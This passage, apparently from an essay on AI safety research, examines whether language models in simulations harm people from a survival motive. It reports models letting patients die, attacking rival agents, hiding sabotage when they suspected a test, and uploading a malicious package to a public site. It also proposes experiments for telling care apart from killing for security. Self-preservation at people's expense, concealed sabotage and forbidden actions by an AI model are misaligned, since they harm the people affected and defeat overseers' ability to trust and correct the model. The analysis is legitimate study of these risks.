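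Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B did so about 31 times per simulation when power was scarce, and about 20 times when every copy already had enough to survive. Nearly two thirds of the harm under scarcity can therefore be explained without a survival motive, because the model did that much harm when it was safe. The hospital patients couldn't threaten the model, so even the additional harm resembles deaths from an AI's industrial expansion more than killing for security.

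Moral instructions helped only partly. When the researchers added them to the prompt, Qwen's count under scarcity fell from about 31 to 21, but models often planned to break the rule first and make up for it later. Having the simulation report a feeling of guilt to the model after each offence brought the count down to about 7.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, a 2025 study, put two AI agents in a simulation without enough energy for both. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. The victims were other AIs, and judging by the percentages, there may have been only six trials of each kind. Still, the attacks don't look like the result of a settled goal, since they became much rarer when the prompt mentioned a game.

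Some prompts suggest a hidden motive to the model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) makes a model choose between preserving itself and following laws and ethics, then give one set of thoughts for users to see and another that nobody will ever know about. A model that writes a selfish secret thought may only be following the prompt's format.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness could bias these results by making a model behave better, to appear safe, or worse, if it treats the people as unreal. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether or how test awareness affected its behavior.

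A model that wrongly thinks its surroundings aren't real can do damage. When Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude had tended to ignore or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public site from which programmers install software. Christiano thought an AI might spare humanity in case it was in a simulation, but that depends on the AI expecting a reward for mercy. An AI that expected a reward only for finishing its task might become more reckless if it thought nothing around it was real.

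It takes a very large number of runs to show that a model is reliable, even if it never suspects a test. If it harms nobody in 20 independent runs, we can rule out a rate of harm above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it recognised 12 of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, the other 8 rule out only a rate above about 31 percent. Confirming even 99.9 percent reliability, which probably wouldn't keep the engineers alive for fifty years, would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

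### What would count as evidence of security killing

To show that a kind AI would kill for security, an experiment would need to establish that a model cares about people and that it kills them anyway because they are dangerous to it. Researchers could test for care in unrelated tasks by checking what the model gives up to protect people who can neither threaten nor reward it. They could then return to the executive scenario and change one fact at a time, as Lynch and colleagues did with the labels. In one version the executive could shut the model down, in another the executive would have lost the authority to do so, and in a third the model could make the executive harmless by cancelling a password.

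| What the model does | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Lets the executive die equally often whether or not the executive can stop it | It is following the story or doesn't care about people |
| Lets the executive die only if the executive can stop it, even when cancelling the password would work as well | It wants security and gives people little or no weight |
| Lets the executive die only if the executive can stop it and nothing milder would work | It may care about people and still kill for security |
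| Never lets the executive die | It has a ban on killing, a high care weight or a suspicion that this is a test |

A kind AI that gives too little weight to its care for people would likely show the third pattern, but none of the experiments described here clearly distinguishes that pattern from the others.

The goal would also have to be the model's own. If a prompt tells a model to serve American interests and it lets someone die for that reason, it may only be obeying, in which case the behaviour should stop when the instruction is removed. A model with a lasting goal should also keep pursuing it when the story or language changes. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, which is hard to reconcile with a settled view about nuclear war.

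Good behaviour is hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that killed someone today would almost certainly lose whatever it hoped to gain, so, like the system on a few rented servers, it would do better to hold back even if it didn't care about people.
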